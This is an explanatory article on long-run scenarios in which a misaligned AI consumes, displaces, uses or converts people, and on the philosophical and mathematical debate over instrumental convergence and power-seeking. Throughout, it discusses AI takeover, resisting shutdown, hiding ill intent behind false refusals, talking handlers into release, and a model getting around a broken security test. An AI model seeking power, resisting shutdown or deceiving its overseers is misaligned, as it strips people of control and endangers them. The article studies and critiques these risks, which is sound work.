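# Human beings as resources for advanced AI: long-run scenarios and how plausible they are

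## What does it mean for an AI to treat people as resources?

Researchers who study the long-run risks of artificial intelligence (AI) describe scenarios in which powerful AI systems pursue their own goals and treat people as a means to them. The systems obtain matter, energy, land, labour, computing hardware or data from people, or from the places they live, without their consent. Such systems would be far more capable than any that exist today, so most claims about these scenarios rest on calculations from physics and economics or on judgement, though experiments on current systems provide evidence about some steps in the scenarios.

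The best-known statement of the idea comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), he wrote that an AI need neither hate nor love a person, because "you are made out of atoms that it can use for something else".

That sentence depends on the argument before it. Yudkowsky had imagined a mind that thinks a million times faster than a human one. It works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that synthesise them to order, and pays or tricks somebody into mixing the vials. The mixture forms a crude molecular machine, which builds a better one, until the AI commands molecular nanotechnology, machinery that assembles things atom by atom and could in principle rework the whole solar system. He guessed that this might take about a week, and said that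 the pathway was only one he had thought up. The remark about atoms then deals with motive. He argued that an AI with that much power kills everyone, even without malice, unless it considers how its rearrangements affect people.

The idea is older than the sentence. It is usually traced to a suggestion credited to Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory. In his example, an AI asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out, takes over the Earth's resources to build more computers to help with the proof. The credit is second-hand. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig gave it to Minsky in the 2003 edition of their AI textbook, while the Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* lists him only as a possible source.

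Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, worked through the same case. His AI turns the solar system into "computronium", matter arranged for computing, and wipes out humanity in the process. He thought this could happen in two ways. The AI might be proving the theorem as a favour to people and fail to foresee the harm, a mistake he thought less likely the more intelligent the AI became. Or its programmers might make the theorem its only ultimate aim, which he thought would take astonishing recklessness. He also expected that a wide range of goals would lead an AI to convert human bodies into computronium. The gain might be tiny, he wrote, but a goal system that takes no account of people would still favour it. At the time, he did not think this a fatal problem for anyone trying to build a safe AI. Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history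 of the field, reports that Yudkowsky has since called most of his work from before 2002 obsolete.

The paperclip example came two years later, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003). Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher then at Oxford, imagined a well-meaning team that mistakenly designs an AI whose top goal is to make paperclips. The AI turns all of the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. Bostrom spent only a few sentences on the example, which he meant to show how much harm a design error could do. He did not single out human bodies, but converting all of the Earth would include its inhabitants, and later retellings, including Burden's, said so explicitly. *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2006), the chapter with the line about atoms, was in draft by the end of August that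 year.

### Terms

A *superintelligence* is an AI system, or a group of them, far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, does not qualify because it was good only at chess. Bostrom's definition is similar. He also excluded companies and the scientific community because their parts are too loosely joined to form one intellect. The definition here is less strict about this, so a large group of AI systems working together can count.

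Bostrom left open whether a superintelligence would run on a digital computer, a network of computers, or even cultured brain tissue. The physical material a mind or computation runs on is called its *substrate*, such as neurons for a person or silicon chips for a chatbot. *Uploading*, or whole brain emulation, would move a mind from one substrate to another by scanning a brain in enough detail to run a working copy of it on a computer. If the scan of a retired violinist succeeded, the copy would remember her first concert and keep her likes and dislikes. Nobody has yet done this to a human being.

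Burden calls an AI aligned when it behaves according to the values of some particular person, institution or humanity as a whole. A *misaligned AI* has goals that depart from what its developers intended in ways that matter to people. For example, developers might want a system that makes its users happy but get one that pursues the outward signs of happiness. An AI that faithfully serves a tyrant might treat the tyrant's subjects as badly as a misaligned AI would, and Bostrom warned of AI built to serve a select few, but this is a separate problem because some people are using others through a machine.

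*Indifference* means having goals that do not depend on what happens to people. For example, a company that drains a marsh to build a car park may kill the frogs without wanting to harm them. Unlike a hostile AI, an indifferent one would not use resources just to make people worse off. A misaligned AI is not necessarily indifferent, because it could have the wrong goals and still care about people a little, or in some warped way.

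A *final goal* is one an agent wants for itself, and an *instrumental goal* is one it wants because it helps reach another. For Bostrom's AI the paperclips are final and the steel is instrumental. (The claim that agents with very different final goals will want many of the same means goes by the name of *instrumental convergence*.)

An *AI takeover* happens when misaligned AI systems gain effectively all power over civilisation without human agreement. For example, AI systems that run the power stations, factories and armies might one day stop taking orders, and nobody could make them obey again. People might also lose their influence bit by bit as AI replaces them in one role after another, without any system seizing power. Some researchers call this *gradual disempowerment*.

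### Four kinds of scenario

The scenarios differ in what the AI takes from people and in what state it leaves them. It helps to consider consent and welfare separately, because an AI can override people's consent without harming their welfare.

In scenarios of *consumption*, the AI uses people for their matter and energy. Its machines break down human bodies, along with forests and livestock, for the carbon and chemical fuel in them, killing everyone without their consent. An indifferent AI would use the most efficient method, regardless of how much pain it caused.

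In *displacement*, the AI takes what people live on, such as land, sunlight or a tolerable climate, but doesn't use their bodies. For instance, it surrounds the Sun with solar collectors, and the Earth goes dark and freezes. People here occupy the resource or depend on it, so strictly speaking they are not the resource themselves. Again the AI acts without their consent, but their welfare depends on how much it leaves them. Losing some land might mean crowding and hunger for some people, while losing all sunlight means extinction.

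An AI might instead put people to *use* alive, as workers, test subjects or hardware. Burden gives the example of an AI that is told to find a cure for cancer and carries out forced experiments on people on an unprecedented scale. People either don't consent or their consent means little, as when a worker accepts the AI's terms because it owns all the food. The AI looks after people only as far as the job requires, so it might keep test subjects healthy or make them sick, depending on which it needs.

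Finally, in *conversion*, the AI turns people into something else by scanning them or by altering their minds or bodies. LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* gives the example of an AI whose final goal is more smiles, as a stand-in for happiness, and that rebuilds every human face to produce them. An AI might alter minds in the same way. Bostrom listed uploading and fine control of human mood and motivation among the technologies that a superintelligence would probably develop.

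Consent and welfare separate most sharply in conversion. An AI could alter people against their will and leave them cheerful and ready to say they approved. It therefore helps to speak of *consent on reflection*, meaning what a person would agree to if well informed and free to think it over. Approval that the AI has installed does not meet that standard. Whether such people are well off depends on what welfare is. If it means feeling good, they may be doing very well. Bostrom had a different view in mind when he wrote of a "false utopia", a state that people today might judge desirable but in which things essential to human flourishing have been permanently lost. For people whom the AI scans, it is also unclear whether the copy feels anything and whether it is the same person.

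People can also agree to be used and still be harmed. Volunteers might consent to uploading, at least formally, because of a false promise that they would wake up inside the computer, and lose their lives as a result.

### The chain of claims

Whichever kind of scenario one has in mind, it comes about only if five things are true:

1. Somebody builds an AI, or a group of them, capable of such things.
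2. Its goals leave people out, in the sense that their consent and welfare carry no real weight in them.
3. It gains enough power that people cannot stop it.
4. Using people, or taking what they live on, serves its goals.
5. Nothing else gives it a reason to hold back.

The claim about goals fits the smile-making AI only if we read it a little loosely. This AI is not indifferent to people, since its final goal is about their faces, but that goal omits everything the people themselves would care about.

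Writers in this debate have often set out the case as a list, so that critics can point to the item they reject. Yudkowsky once gave the economist Bryan Caplan such a list and asked which statements he denied. Caplan (2016) replied point by point. He agreed with the first item that AIs are not "automatically nice", but complained that the rest of it was too full of jargon for him to know whether he agreed. Without a list, people easily confuse three questions: whether a misaligned superintelligence will ever exist (claims 1 to 3), whether it would gain anything from using people (claim 4), and whether it would have a reason not to (claim 5). For example, someone can think human bodies are nearly worthless as raw material and still expect a misaligned superintelligence to be built.

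The probability of the whole chain is the probability of the first claim multiplied by the probability of each later claim given the ones before it. If each of the five claims had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chain would have about a 33 per cent chance. If each had a 50 per cent chance, the chain would have about a 3 per cent chance. Moderate disagreements about each claim can therefore add up to a very large disagreement about the outcome. These inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real probabilities.

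In his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic, Yudkowsky warned that each added detail also lowers a story's probability, even though people often rate the more detailed story as likelier. "An AI uses human brains as processors" cannot be more probable than "an AI uses people in some way". The four kinds of scenario require different things of claim 4. Displacement requires only that land or sunlight be useful to the AI. Keeping people as workers or hardware makes sense only if they do some job better or with fewer resources than machines the AI could build instead.

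Each claim needs its own kind of evidence. Evidence on whether somebody will build such an AI comes from measured trends in what AI systems can do, forecasts, and some physics. In his chapter, Yudkowsky notes that the fastest neurons fire about 1,000 times a second, nerve fibres carry signals at no more than about 150 metres a second, and each operation at a synapse gives off more than a million times the minimum heat that thermodynamics requires. He concluded that a brain running a million times faster is physically possible and would get through a year of thought in 31 seconds. Forecasts are still needed to estimate when, if ever, anybody will build such a thing, because his calculation only covers what the laws of nature permit.

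The evidence about what goals an advanced AI might have is partly philosophical. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defended the orthogonality thesis, which says that, with some caveats, more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. If he is right, an extremely capable AI could care only about paperclips, but this doesn't tell us how likely developers are to produce one. Experiments provide more direct evidence of likelihood because researchers can train a model and then test what it pursues, though they have to use systems weaker than the advanced AI in question.

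Whether an AI could gain enough power depends on computer security, military and economic strength, and how easily it could persuade or deceive people. In 2003, Bostrom suggested that an AI confined to a text screen might talk its handlers into releasing it. The "preliminary experimental evidence" he cited was a role-play in which Yudkowsky played the AI. Researchers can now study real systems and real incidents. AI systems would not strictly need to be superintelligent to gain this power. *AI could defeat all of us combined*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, argues that systems no more intelligent than people could still defeat humanity if they quickly came to rival it in numbers and resources.

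Working out what an AI would gain from people is mostly a matter of calculating how much energy a body or a field of wheat contains, what extracting it would require, and how a brain compares with a chip. But the answer also depends on how we assume the AI makes choices. Much of the early writing supposed that a superintelligence would maximise expected utility, which means scoring every possible outcome by how well it meets the AI's goals and taking the action with the highest average score, weighted by probability. Such an agent would pursue any net gain, however small. Burden points out that human beings, the most generally intelligent creatures known, do not obviously behave like this, and that it is unclear whether a superintelligence would.

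The hardest of the five claims to test is that nothing else holds the AI back, because it rules out many possible reasons for restraint. The AI might gain more by trading with people than by robbing them, or it might fear retaliation from them or from another AI. Researchers can use economics and game theory to work out when those reasons would be strong. The AI might also have *slight care*, a very weak preference for people to survive, worth perhaps a billionth of its resources. Researchers can test current models for something like this, but whether it would last in a much more powerful system is, for now, a matter of judgement.

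## Why would an AI with unrelated goals want what people have?

An AI whose final goal has nothing to do with people might still want their land, energy or bodies as a means to that goal. Whatever the goal, more energy and more computers would usually help, and the AI would usually do better if it survived and kept its goals. Stephen Omohundro, an American computer scientist, made this argument in 2008. He called the tendencies to acquire resources, survive and preserve goals "basic drives", and expected advanced AI systems to have them unless somebody counteracted them. Bostrom found the word "drive" unhelpful because it suggests an inner urge. He pointed out that most people fill in their tax returns because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of much else that they want, and nobody would normally say they have a drive to do it.

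In his 2012 version of the thesis, Bostrom held that attaining certain things would "increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across many situations and final goals, "implying that these instrumental values are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". His list includes resources, survival, stable goals, greater intelligence and better technology. Critics have mostly attacked his inference from what would be useful to what agents will probably do.

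### A universe of regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares, who both worked at Yudkowsky's institute, tried to turn the argument into mathematics in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016). They wanted to answer people such as the physicist Frank Tipler, who thought that resources are too plentiful for a powerful AI to bother with humanity's share. They granted that nobody can predict the exact plans of something much cleverer than themselves, but a person can be confident of losing to a strong chess program without being able to predict its next move.

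Their model universe is a set of separate regions. At each step, an agent chooses an action in each region, which determines that region's next state. The agent also has a pool of resources to divide among the regions. Some actions require particular resources, and an action can use resources up or produce new ones. Resources can include designs as well as matter and energy. A rocket design would count, for example, because it makes actions possible in regions that the agent could not otherwise reach.

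The agent scores the final state of the universe by adding up a score for each region:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Here sᵢ is the final state of region i, and Uᵢ(sᵢ) is the score the agent gives that state. The agent follows whichever possible plan leads to the highest total score. It is *indifferent* to a region if it gives every state of that region the same score, whether the region holds a city or bare rock.

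Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for one region a "cheap lunch" if every action in it gives back the resources it used and at least one action also produces something new. If the plan needs no resources to begin with, it is a "free lunch". They had in mind things like solar panels, which take energy to make but later return it.

Suppose an AI cares only about paperclips. In its workshop, each unit of energy makes one paperclip, which adds one point to its score. People live in a separate region, which adds 50 points whatever happens there. The AI starts with 10 units of energy. If it first uses 4 of them to run machines that strip the human region's fields and forests, it recovers those 4 and gains 6 more, which leaves 16 for the workshop.

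| Plan | Workshop | Human region | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the human region alone | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Strip it first | 16 | 50 | 66 |

The 50 points appear in both rows, so they cannot affect the choice. In this model, an agent that is indifferent to people has no reason to leave them alone, and six extra paperclips are enough to make it act.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved the general version. Suppose a "cheap lunch" is available in a region to which the agent is indifferent, and taking it uses only resources that the agent's best plan leaves idle. Then the agent loses nothing by taking it, and at least one of its best plans produces new resources in that region. All of its best plans do so if those resources also allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could get without them.

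A further theorem shows that an agent that cares somewhat about the region will still extract resources there if it gains more elsewhere than the most that anything in the region could matter to it. In the example, stripping the human region gains the AI 6 points elsewhere. It would go ahead if that lowered its score for the region by 3 points, but would leave the people alone if it lowered the score by 8.

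The theorems guarantee only that the agent does something in the region that yields new resources. That could be as mild as putting up a solar panel in a desert, or buying timber if trade yielded more than force. How much the agent takes depends on whether each further unit still helps it reach its goal. In the example, each unit makes another paperclip, so the AI takes all six. Benson-Tilsen and Soares thought an AI would very likely gain more resources from the real Earth than it used, given how much energy sunlight and living things offer. In reply to Tipler, they argued that even if the AI could get far more elsewhere, it would take the Earth's resources as well, unless getting them used up more than it gained.

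The paper's closing example suggests that people would not necessarily be safe in a region that the AI values. In this "Bit Universe", each region is a row of bits, and each bit is a 1, a 0 or an X, which stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 1 or a 0 to gain a unit of energy, which permanently turns that bit into an X. It can also spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Its score is the number of 1s, weighted by region. If the human region has a weight of zero, the agent burns every bit in it, or all but one, provided that the other regions start with at least as many 0s as the human region has bits.

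If the human region has a positive weight and starts as 0, 0, 1, 1, the agent burns the first 0 and uses the energy to turn the second into a 1. The region becomes X, 1, 1, 1, which scores higher because it has three 1s instead of two. If the inhabitants liked the old pattern, they have lost it even though the agent cared about their region, because it cared about the number of 1s and not the pattern they liked.

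This result depends on the agent's values differing from the inhabitants'. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expected such a difference because human preferences are complicated and an AI's would be independent of them. That is a judgement about real AI systems, which their theorems neither support nor refute.

The model also makes some strong assumptions:

- There is one agent. Other agents can exist only as part of the scenery, and the agent must be able to predict how they will react to it.
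- Its goals never change.
- It always finds the best plan, which amounts to being more or less omniscient.
- What it does in one region affects the others only through the resources it gains or spends.

Each of these could fail in ways that matter to people. For instance, the inhabitants of the human region might sabotage the workshop, or smoke from the burning forests might drift into it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledged most of this. They argued that a limited agent would probably strip the region too if it could work out how, but said their model could not show when it would start doing so.

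The assumption that an AI's goals stay fixed has critics. Bostrom thought that agents would normally protect their final goals but listed several exceptions. For example, an AI might give itself the goal of honouring its promises and let others verify this so that they would make deals with it. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, go further and argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals at all. If they are right, a perfectly rational AI might give up on making paperclips halfway through, though nothing in their conclusion requires it to.

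### From useful to pursued

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that people often treat as one. *Goal Realization* is the claim that certain things, such as power, would improve the chances of achieving a wide range of goals. *Goal Pursuit* is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things. *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit* is the claim that these agents would probably pursue them so far that success would permanently and disastrously disempower humanity.

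Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, mostly does not challenge Goal Realization. Sharadin does, arguing in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024) that the thesis needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and that the existing accounts he considers do not support its dangerous form. Thorstad thinks that Goal Pursuit is much harder to show. He has plenty of uses for money, for example, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He argues that the leading arguments do not establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, on which the prediction of disaster depends.

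Another philosopher, Gallow, questions the same step in *Instrumental Divergence* because pursuing a useful resource has costs. A billion dollars might help him achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to pursue it because he values his time more and would probably fail. Some people reply that a superintelligence could acquire resources much more easily than a person can. Gallow answers that a cost is just something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who calls the costs low is already assuming something about what the AI wants. This answer seems hasty, because spent energy and failed attempts are costs for almost any agent with something left to achieve, and a more capable agent would spend less energy and fail less often.

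These objections don't refute the theorems. Benson-Tilsen and Soares had allowed for the resources an agent uses up in acquiring more, by considering cases where it gets back at least as much as it uses. They had also allowed for scruples like Thorstad's, which would appear as a large drop in the agent's score when it harms the region. But the theorems' warning applies to an AI that cares little or nothing about people, and a critic can fairly ask why anyone should expect to get one.

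Thorstad pressed this question in an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). He found it plausible but unsurprising that an agent which cares nothing for people would treat them badly, just as he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them up every morning. In the Bit Universe, someone assigns the agent's weights, presumably its designers, and they could easily give the human region a large weight. The agent would then move resources into that region. Thorstad also suggested simple safeguards, such as having the agent estimate how likely people are to judge an action morally acceptable and mark the action down accordingly.

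But a large weight would not be enough by itself, because an agent that counts 1s would put more effort into filling a heavily weighted region with 1s, whatever the inhabitants thought of it. Developers also train today's AI systems on examples and feedback and then test how they behave, rather than typing in a weight for humanity. It is therefore far from clear that giving a system the right concern for people would be what Thorstad calls "a simple matter".

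Gallow considered what an AI would do if we knew nothing about its goals. He assumed for the sake of argument that it would have desires and that we should treat them as a random draw from all possible desires. He then proved that in a one-off choice between any two options, such desires are as likely to favour one as the other. An AI that wants to compute digits of pi, for instance, might not want to interrupt its calculations to repurpose humanity's atoms. When there are more than two options, or several choices in a row, the AI leans towards options that leave less to chance, preserve its desires or give it more choices later. Gallow found no similar bias towards survival, self-improvement or resources as such. The biases can also be modest. In one of his illustrations, the chances of an AI picking each of three options were about 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

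Gallow's result for one-off choices has little bearing on resources, because an AI would acquire resources to use them later. The lean towards having more choices later is more relevant but still inconclusive, as Gallow explained in a comment on an online draft of the paper. If an early move opens up many choices, more of the AI's possible plans begin with that move, which makes the AI more likely to pick one of them. But those plans also leave more to chance, which makes the AI less likely to pick them. Gallow wrote that he had "no idea which of these biases will win out".

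In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues also used a count of possible goals. They proved that, in their model, keeping options open is the better choice under most ways of shuffling an agent's rewards. An agent that has shut down has no options left, so they concluded that most such agents would resist shutdown. They also conjectured that agents which plan far ahead would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. In reply, Thorstad imagines that the designers replace the "off" state with Dreamland, a huge set of harmless states, such as counting sheep. The agent can move among these states but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same reasoning implies that most agents would choose to go there. Objecting that a sophisticated agent would see through the trick means giving up on counting options as a guide to what the agent would do.

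Thorstad's deeper complaint is that we learn little about an agent from what it would do if somebody shuffled its values. If his own values were shuffled over the things he could do to an old lady at a road crossing, most of the results would have him rob, blackmail or murder her, but he helps her across because he was brought up to. Training might do the same for an AI, or it might fail to. Either way, developers do not choose goals at random, so a proof about random goals cannot show how well their training works.

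Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds more truth in the thesis. He treats power as the range of outcomes, or of odds over outcomes, that an agent can bring about. If one position lets an agent do everything another would and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the position extends that range in every direction, practically any agent will choose it and accept at least a small risk to get it. He suggests that money, energy and computing power come close to this, but admits that the claim involves quite a bit of idealisation.

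Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. In a version of his main example with four possible outcomes, position A lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. Position B lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the other three at 1/6 each. Which position is more powerful?

An agent that would be happy with three of the four outcomes prefers A, which guarantees it a good result, to B, which gives it a 5/6 chance of one. An agent that would be happy with only one of the four prefers B, which gives it a 1/2 chance, to A, which gives it a 1/3 chance. Tarsney proved that no measure of power can both rank every such pair of positions and predict what an agent with unknown goals is likely to choose. To predict the choice in these cases, we need to know something about what the agent wants.

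The exception is absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. No agent could be in a better position, and near-absolute power is almost as attractive. An AI with a good chance of getting it would be tempted unless it could already expect a very good result without it, or trying meant giving up a great deal. In a world like the present one, where even the most powerful individuals have no prospect of absolute power and trying for more power is risky, he thinks we may learn rather little from the thesis. If he is right, whether an AI would want what people have depends partly on whether it could take over, because the better its chances, the more reason we have to expect it to try.

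Tarsney leaves open how often one agent's power comes at another's expense. It doesn't have to: if friends ordering pizza would all go along with anyone's suggestion, each has absolute power over the toppings. Agents come into conflict when they want different things and will not give way. Tarsney also remarks that a 50/50 chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about, so Gallow's even odds are less comforting than they sound.

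### Curing cancer as fast as possible

An AI could have a use for people even if its goal were less odd than making paperclips. In a passage that Thorstad quotes from the 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell imagines people asking a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, because somebody dies of it every 3.5 seconds. Within hours, the system has read all the medical literature and proposed millions of untested compounds. Within weeks, it has given every living person several kinds of tumour, because testing the compounds on everyone at once is the fastest way to find a cure.

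In this story, the AI's goal makes people valuable to it, because living human bodies are the best available test of a treatment for humans. Gallow gives a contrasting example of an AI that wants only to bring somebody a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. It would be irrational for this AI to hoard resources or repurpose anybody's atoms, because that would only delay the milk. Both AIs are in a hurry, but the second already has everything it needs for the trip, while curing cancer requires a vast amount of evidence that nobody has yet.

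Thorstad thinks Russell's story assumes an AI with a primitive grasp of morality and of human instructions. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he describes as far from the best, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as fast as it could. It suggested several reasonable approaches. When he asked whether it would consider giving everybody tumours to speed up the research, it refused and answered that its goal would be to end suffering and save lives. He concluded that it had understood it was not meant to pursue the goal at all costs.

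This is good evidence about understanding. An AI that can't tell what people mean by an order might cause a disaster by taking it literally, but current language models plainly can tell. Russell's system, though, might know that nobody wants the tumours and go ahead anyway, because its only goal is a fast cure. A correct answer to a moral question does not rule this out.

A stated refusal does not settle what a system would do either. Thorstad concedes that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would gain little by saying so. How much a refusal should reassure us therefore depends on how well an ill-meaning system could hide its aims. Suppose, using invented figures, that 99 per cent of well-meaning systems would refuse when asked, and that 95 per cent of ill-meaning ones would lie and refuse too. Someone who began at even odds would be only 51 per cent confident after a refusal that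 the system meant well. If only 10 per cent of ill-meaning systems refused, because the rest were too naive to lie, that confidence would rise to 91 per cent. A refusal may therefore be useful evidence when it comes from a weak model but very little evidence when it comes from a superintelligence. We would learn more by giving models real opportunities to act and seeing what they do, as researchers have begun to do.

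Thorstad also makes an argument that does not rely on models' self-reports. He writes that some misalignment is unsurprising, since even an AI that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would count as misaligned. A catastrophe requires a far larger error. The AI would have to give much too little weight to avoiding human disempowerment, or value some other goal enough to outweigh it. The documented cases of AI systems learning the wrong goal are small by comparison and often involve very simple systems. In one, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, but it learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. He expects such errors to become rarer and narrower as systems get more capable and train in a wider range of settings. That is reasonable for ordinary situations, but no training can include a real chance to take over the world, so an AI that had one would always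 be in a new situation.

### Could an AI want only a little?

The milk errand suggests a way out, because an AI with a small goal would have little use for more resources. If the AI in the two-region example had wanted only ten paperclips, it would have had enough energy from the start, and the other six units would have bought it nothing. (Being indifferent, it would have had no reason to spare the human region either.)

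An AI with a small goal can still want a lot of resources if it wants to be as sure as possible of reaching that goal. An AI that maximises the *probability* that ten paperclips exist could always use a little more energy to make spares, guard them or count them again. This is also a problem for one of Thorstad's suggested fixes, a cap on how good any outcome can be for the agent. A cap makes large gambles less attractive, but an agent just below it may still want the last fraction of a per cent. Modest goals therefore help only if the AI also pursues them modestly. The economist Herbert Simon proposed something like this in 1956 with agents that "satisfice", accepting any plan that passes a set threshold.

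Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* gives several reasons to doubt that modest AI would keep anyone safe. The simplest is commercial. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. If OpenAI stopped there, Meta or one of a dozen startups would carry on. Companies make money from systems that solve hard problems, and he argues that training on hard problems produces systems that persist. He cites OpenAI's o1 model, which found a way around a broken security test. He also mentions the chess program Stockfish, which defends every pawn although it has no feelings about them. A version that gave pawns away when it was sure of winning would be no simpler to build.

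Companies will surely not be content with an AI that does nothing, but an AI can be persistent without being ambitious. The chess program Stockfish searches persistently for winning moves, yet it has never tried to get hold of a second computer, because its search covers only chess moves. Customers also have reasons to prefer a system that works hard on the task they set it and then stops, without running up bills or breaking into things. Market pressure will favour this kind of restraint, though perhaps only where customers can see the difference.

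Yudkowsky's case is stronger if one boundlessly ambitious AI is enough. If each of 100 AI systems independently had a 2 per cent chance of being that ambitious, there would be an 87 per cent chance that at least one was. The chance would be lower if the systems resembled one another, as they might if companies copied each other's methods. The ambitious system would also have to overcome the other 99, so the argument works best if one AI can become far more powerful than the rest.

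His second reply is that satisficing is unstable. A very lazy person who could build energetic genies to do the work might find that the laziest option. Similarly, a satisficing AI could meet its threshold by building a successor that maximises, or by rewriting itself into a maximiser. Benson-Tilsen and Soares had made the same point about Simon's proposal, though they still thought some form of limited agent was worth exploring.

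This shows that a satisficer may build a maximiser, since that plan passes the threshold, but not that it will, since many other plans pass too. If the AI takes the first adequate plan it finds, or the one that needs the least effort, it might just make the ten paperclips, because designing a powerful new AI is a roundabout way to get them. The risk grows with time, though, because an AI that has handed over to a maximiser may not be able to take control back. If the chance of handing over were 1 in 1,000 at each decision, the chance of it happening at least once in 1,000 decisions would be about 63 per cent. A rule against building ambitious successors might help, if somebody could state it precisely and get an AI to follow it.

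Yudkowsky also warns against taking comfort from people who seem to want little. Nobody has offered them a button that would let them change the world, so we don't know what they would do with one. The same caution applies to an AI that has only run errands. But it would be equally mistaken to assume that the AI has a hidden ambition just because nobody has been able to rule one out.

Finally, he argues that an AI's goals need not all be large. Training might give it a jumble of a hundred goals, and if just one of them covered enough of the world that a little more energy always helped, the AI would have a reason to collect all the sunlight it could. He thinks such a goal is likely because goals that range over the whole world are simpler than goals with built-in limits on space, time and effort. He offers no measurement to support this judgement about what training tends to produce. The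 hundred goals could also include some that discourage taking the sunlight, such as an aversion to taking what belongs to people. The AI's behaviour would then depend on how strong each goal was. In the two-region example, where stripping the human region gained the AI 6 points, an aversion worth 8 points would have stopped it.

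## How much would an AI gain from people and the Earth, and what would sparing them cost?

In the two-region example, the AI gained six paperclips by stripping the region where people lived. We can roughly estimate the real-world gain because scientists have measured how much living matter the Earth holds and how much sunlight it receives. Most of this is arithmetic, with the main exception of how long an AI would have to delay its plans to spare people. Even the researchers who give a number for that delay are guessing.

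### Bodies and forests

Human beings contain about 0.06 billion tonnes of carbon, according to the census of living things by Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), in *The biomass distribution on Earth*. Doubling the carbon gives a good approximation of dry weight, so humanity's dry weight comes to about 120 million tonnes, or 15 kilograms for each of 8 billion people. (The census takes the average person, children included, to weigh 50 kilograms. Most of the rest is water.)

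The census does not cover energy, so we assume that human dry matter releases an average of 30 megajoules per kilogram when it burns. This is generous, because pure fat releases about 39 megajoules per kilogram, protein rather less, and bone mineral almost nothing. At that average, one person's dry matter holds 450 megajoules, about as much as 14 litres of petrol, and all 8 billion people together hold about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ joules.

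The Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, so it receives as much energy in 21 seconds as an AI could get by burning everyone's bodies. If people's dry matter were all fat, the equivalent would be 27 seconds of sunlight. Burning one body would yield about 450 megajoules. A living body runs on about 100 watts, the figure Yudkowsky uses, so it consumes that much energy as food in 52 days. An AI that was feeding people would save more energy by not feeding them for two months than it could get by burning them.

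People would also provide little raw material. Our bodies make up about one part in 15 trillion of the Earth's mass. Livestock contain nearly twice as much carbon as we do, and plants contain 7,500 times as much. An AI could use a person's atoms for something else, as Yudkowsky remarked, but it could get the same atoms almost anywhere.

Forests and fields are a better source of energy. In the essay *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares, Benson-Tilsen's co-author on the theorems about resources, recalled that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a square metre of sunlight for a day. He warned that he had not done the calculation for years.

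His memory was roughly right, at least for dry land. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that living things on land contain 470 billion tonnes of carbon, or about 6.4 kilograms of dry matter on an average square metre. Most of it is plant matter, which releases about 20 megajoules per kilogram, so the square metre holds about 127 megajoules. Averaged over the globe, a day's sunlight brings 29 megajoules per square metre to the top of the atmosphere, and about half of that reaches the ground. Living things on land therefore hold about 4 days' worth of the sunlight above the atmosphere, or about 9 days' worth of the sunlight at the surface. Living things under an average square metre of sea hold only about an hour's worth.

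But a forest burns only once, while sunlight arrives every day. The table compares the two stores of energy with the flows an AI might use instead. The figure for world energy use, about 180,000 terawatt-hours in 2022, comes from *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024).

| Store | Energy | Time for sunlight on Earth to deliver it | Time for the world to use it at the 2022 rate | Time for the whole Sun to emit it |
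|---|---|---|---|---|
| All human bodies | 3.6 × 10¹⁸ joules | 21 seconds | 2 days | 9 billionths of a second |
| All living things | 2.2 × 10²² joules | 35 hours | 34 years | 60 millionths of a second |

The biosphere's value to an AI thus depends on when the AI uses it. At today's rate of energy use, 34 years' supply is a great deal. Once the AI's industry used 100 times as much energy, the same forests would last about four months, and at 10,000 times, little more than a day.

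By the test in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's reply to Tipler, even a small store of energy would be worth taking to an indifferent AI if it yielded more than it took to obtain. Forests clearly pass this test, since people have burned wood for profit throughout history, but human bodies may not. If finding, catching and processing a person took more energy than 14 litres of petrol contain, an AI that wanted only fuel would leave that person alone.

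### Too hot to live in

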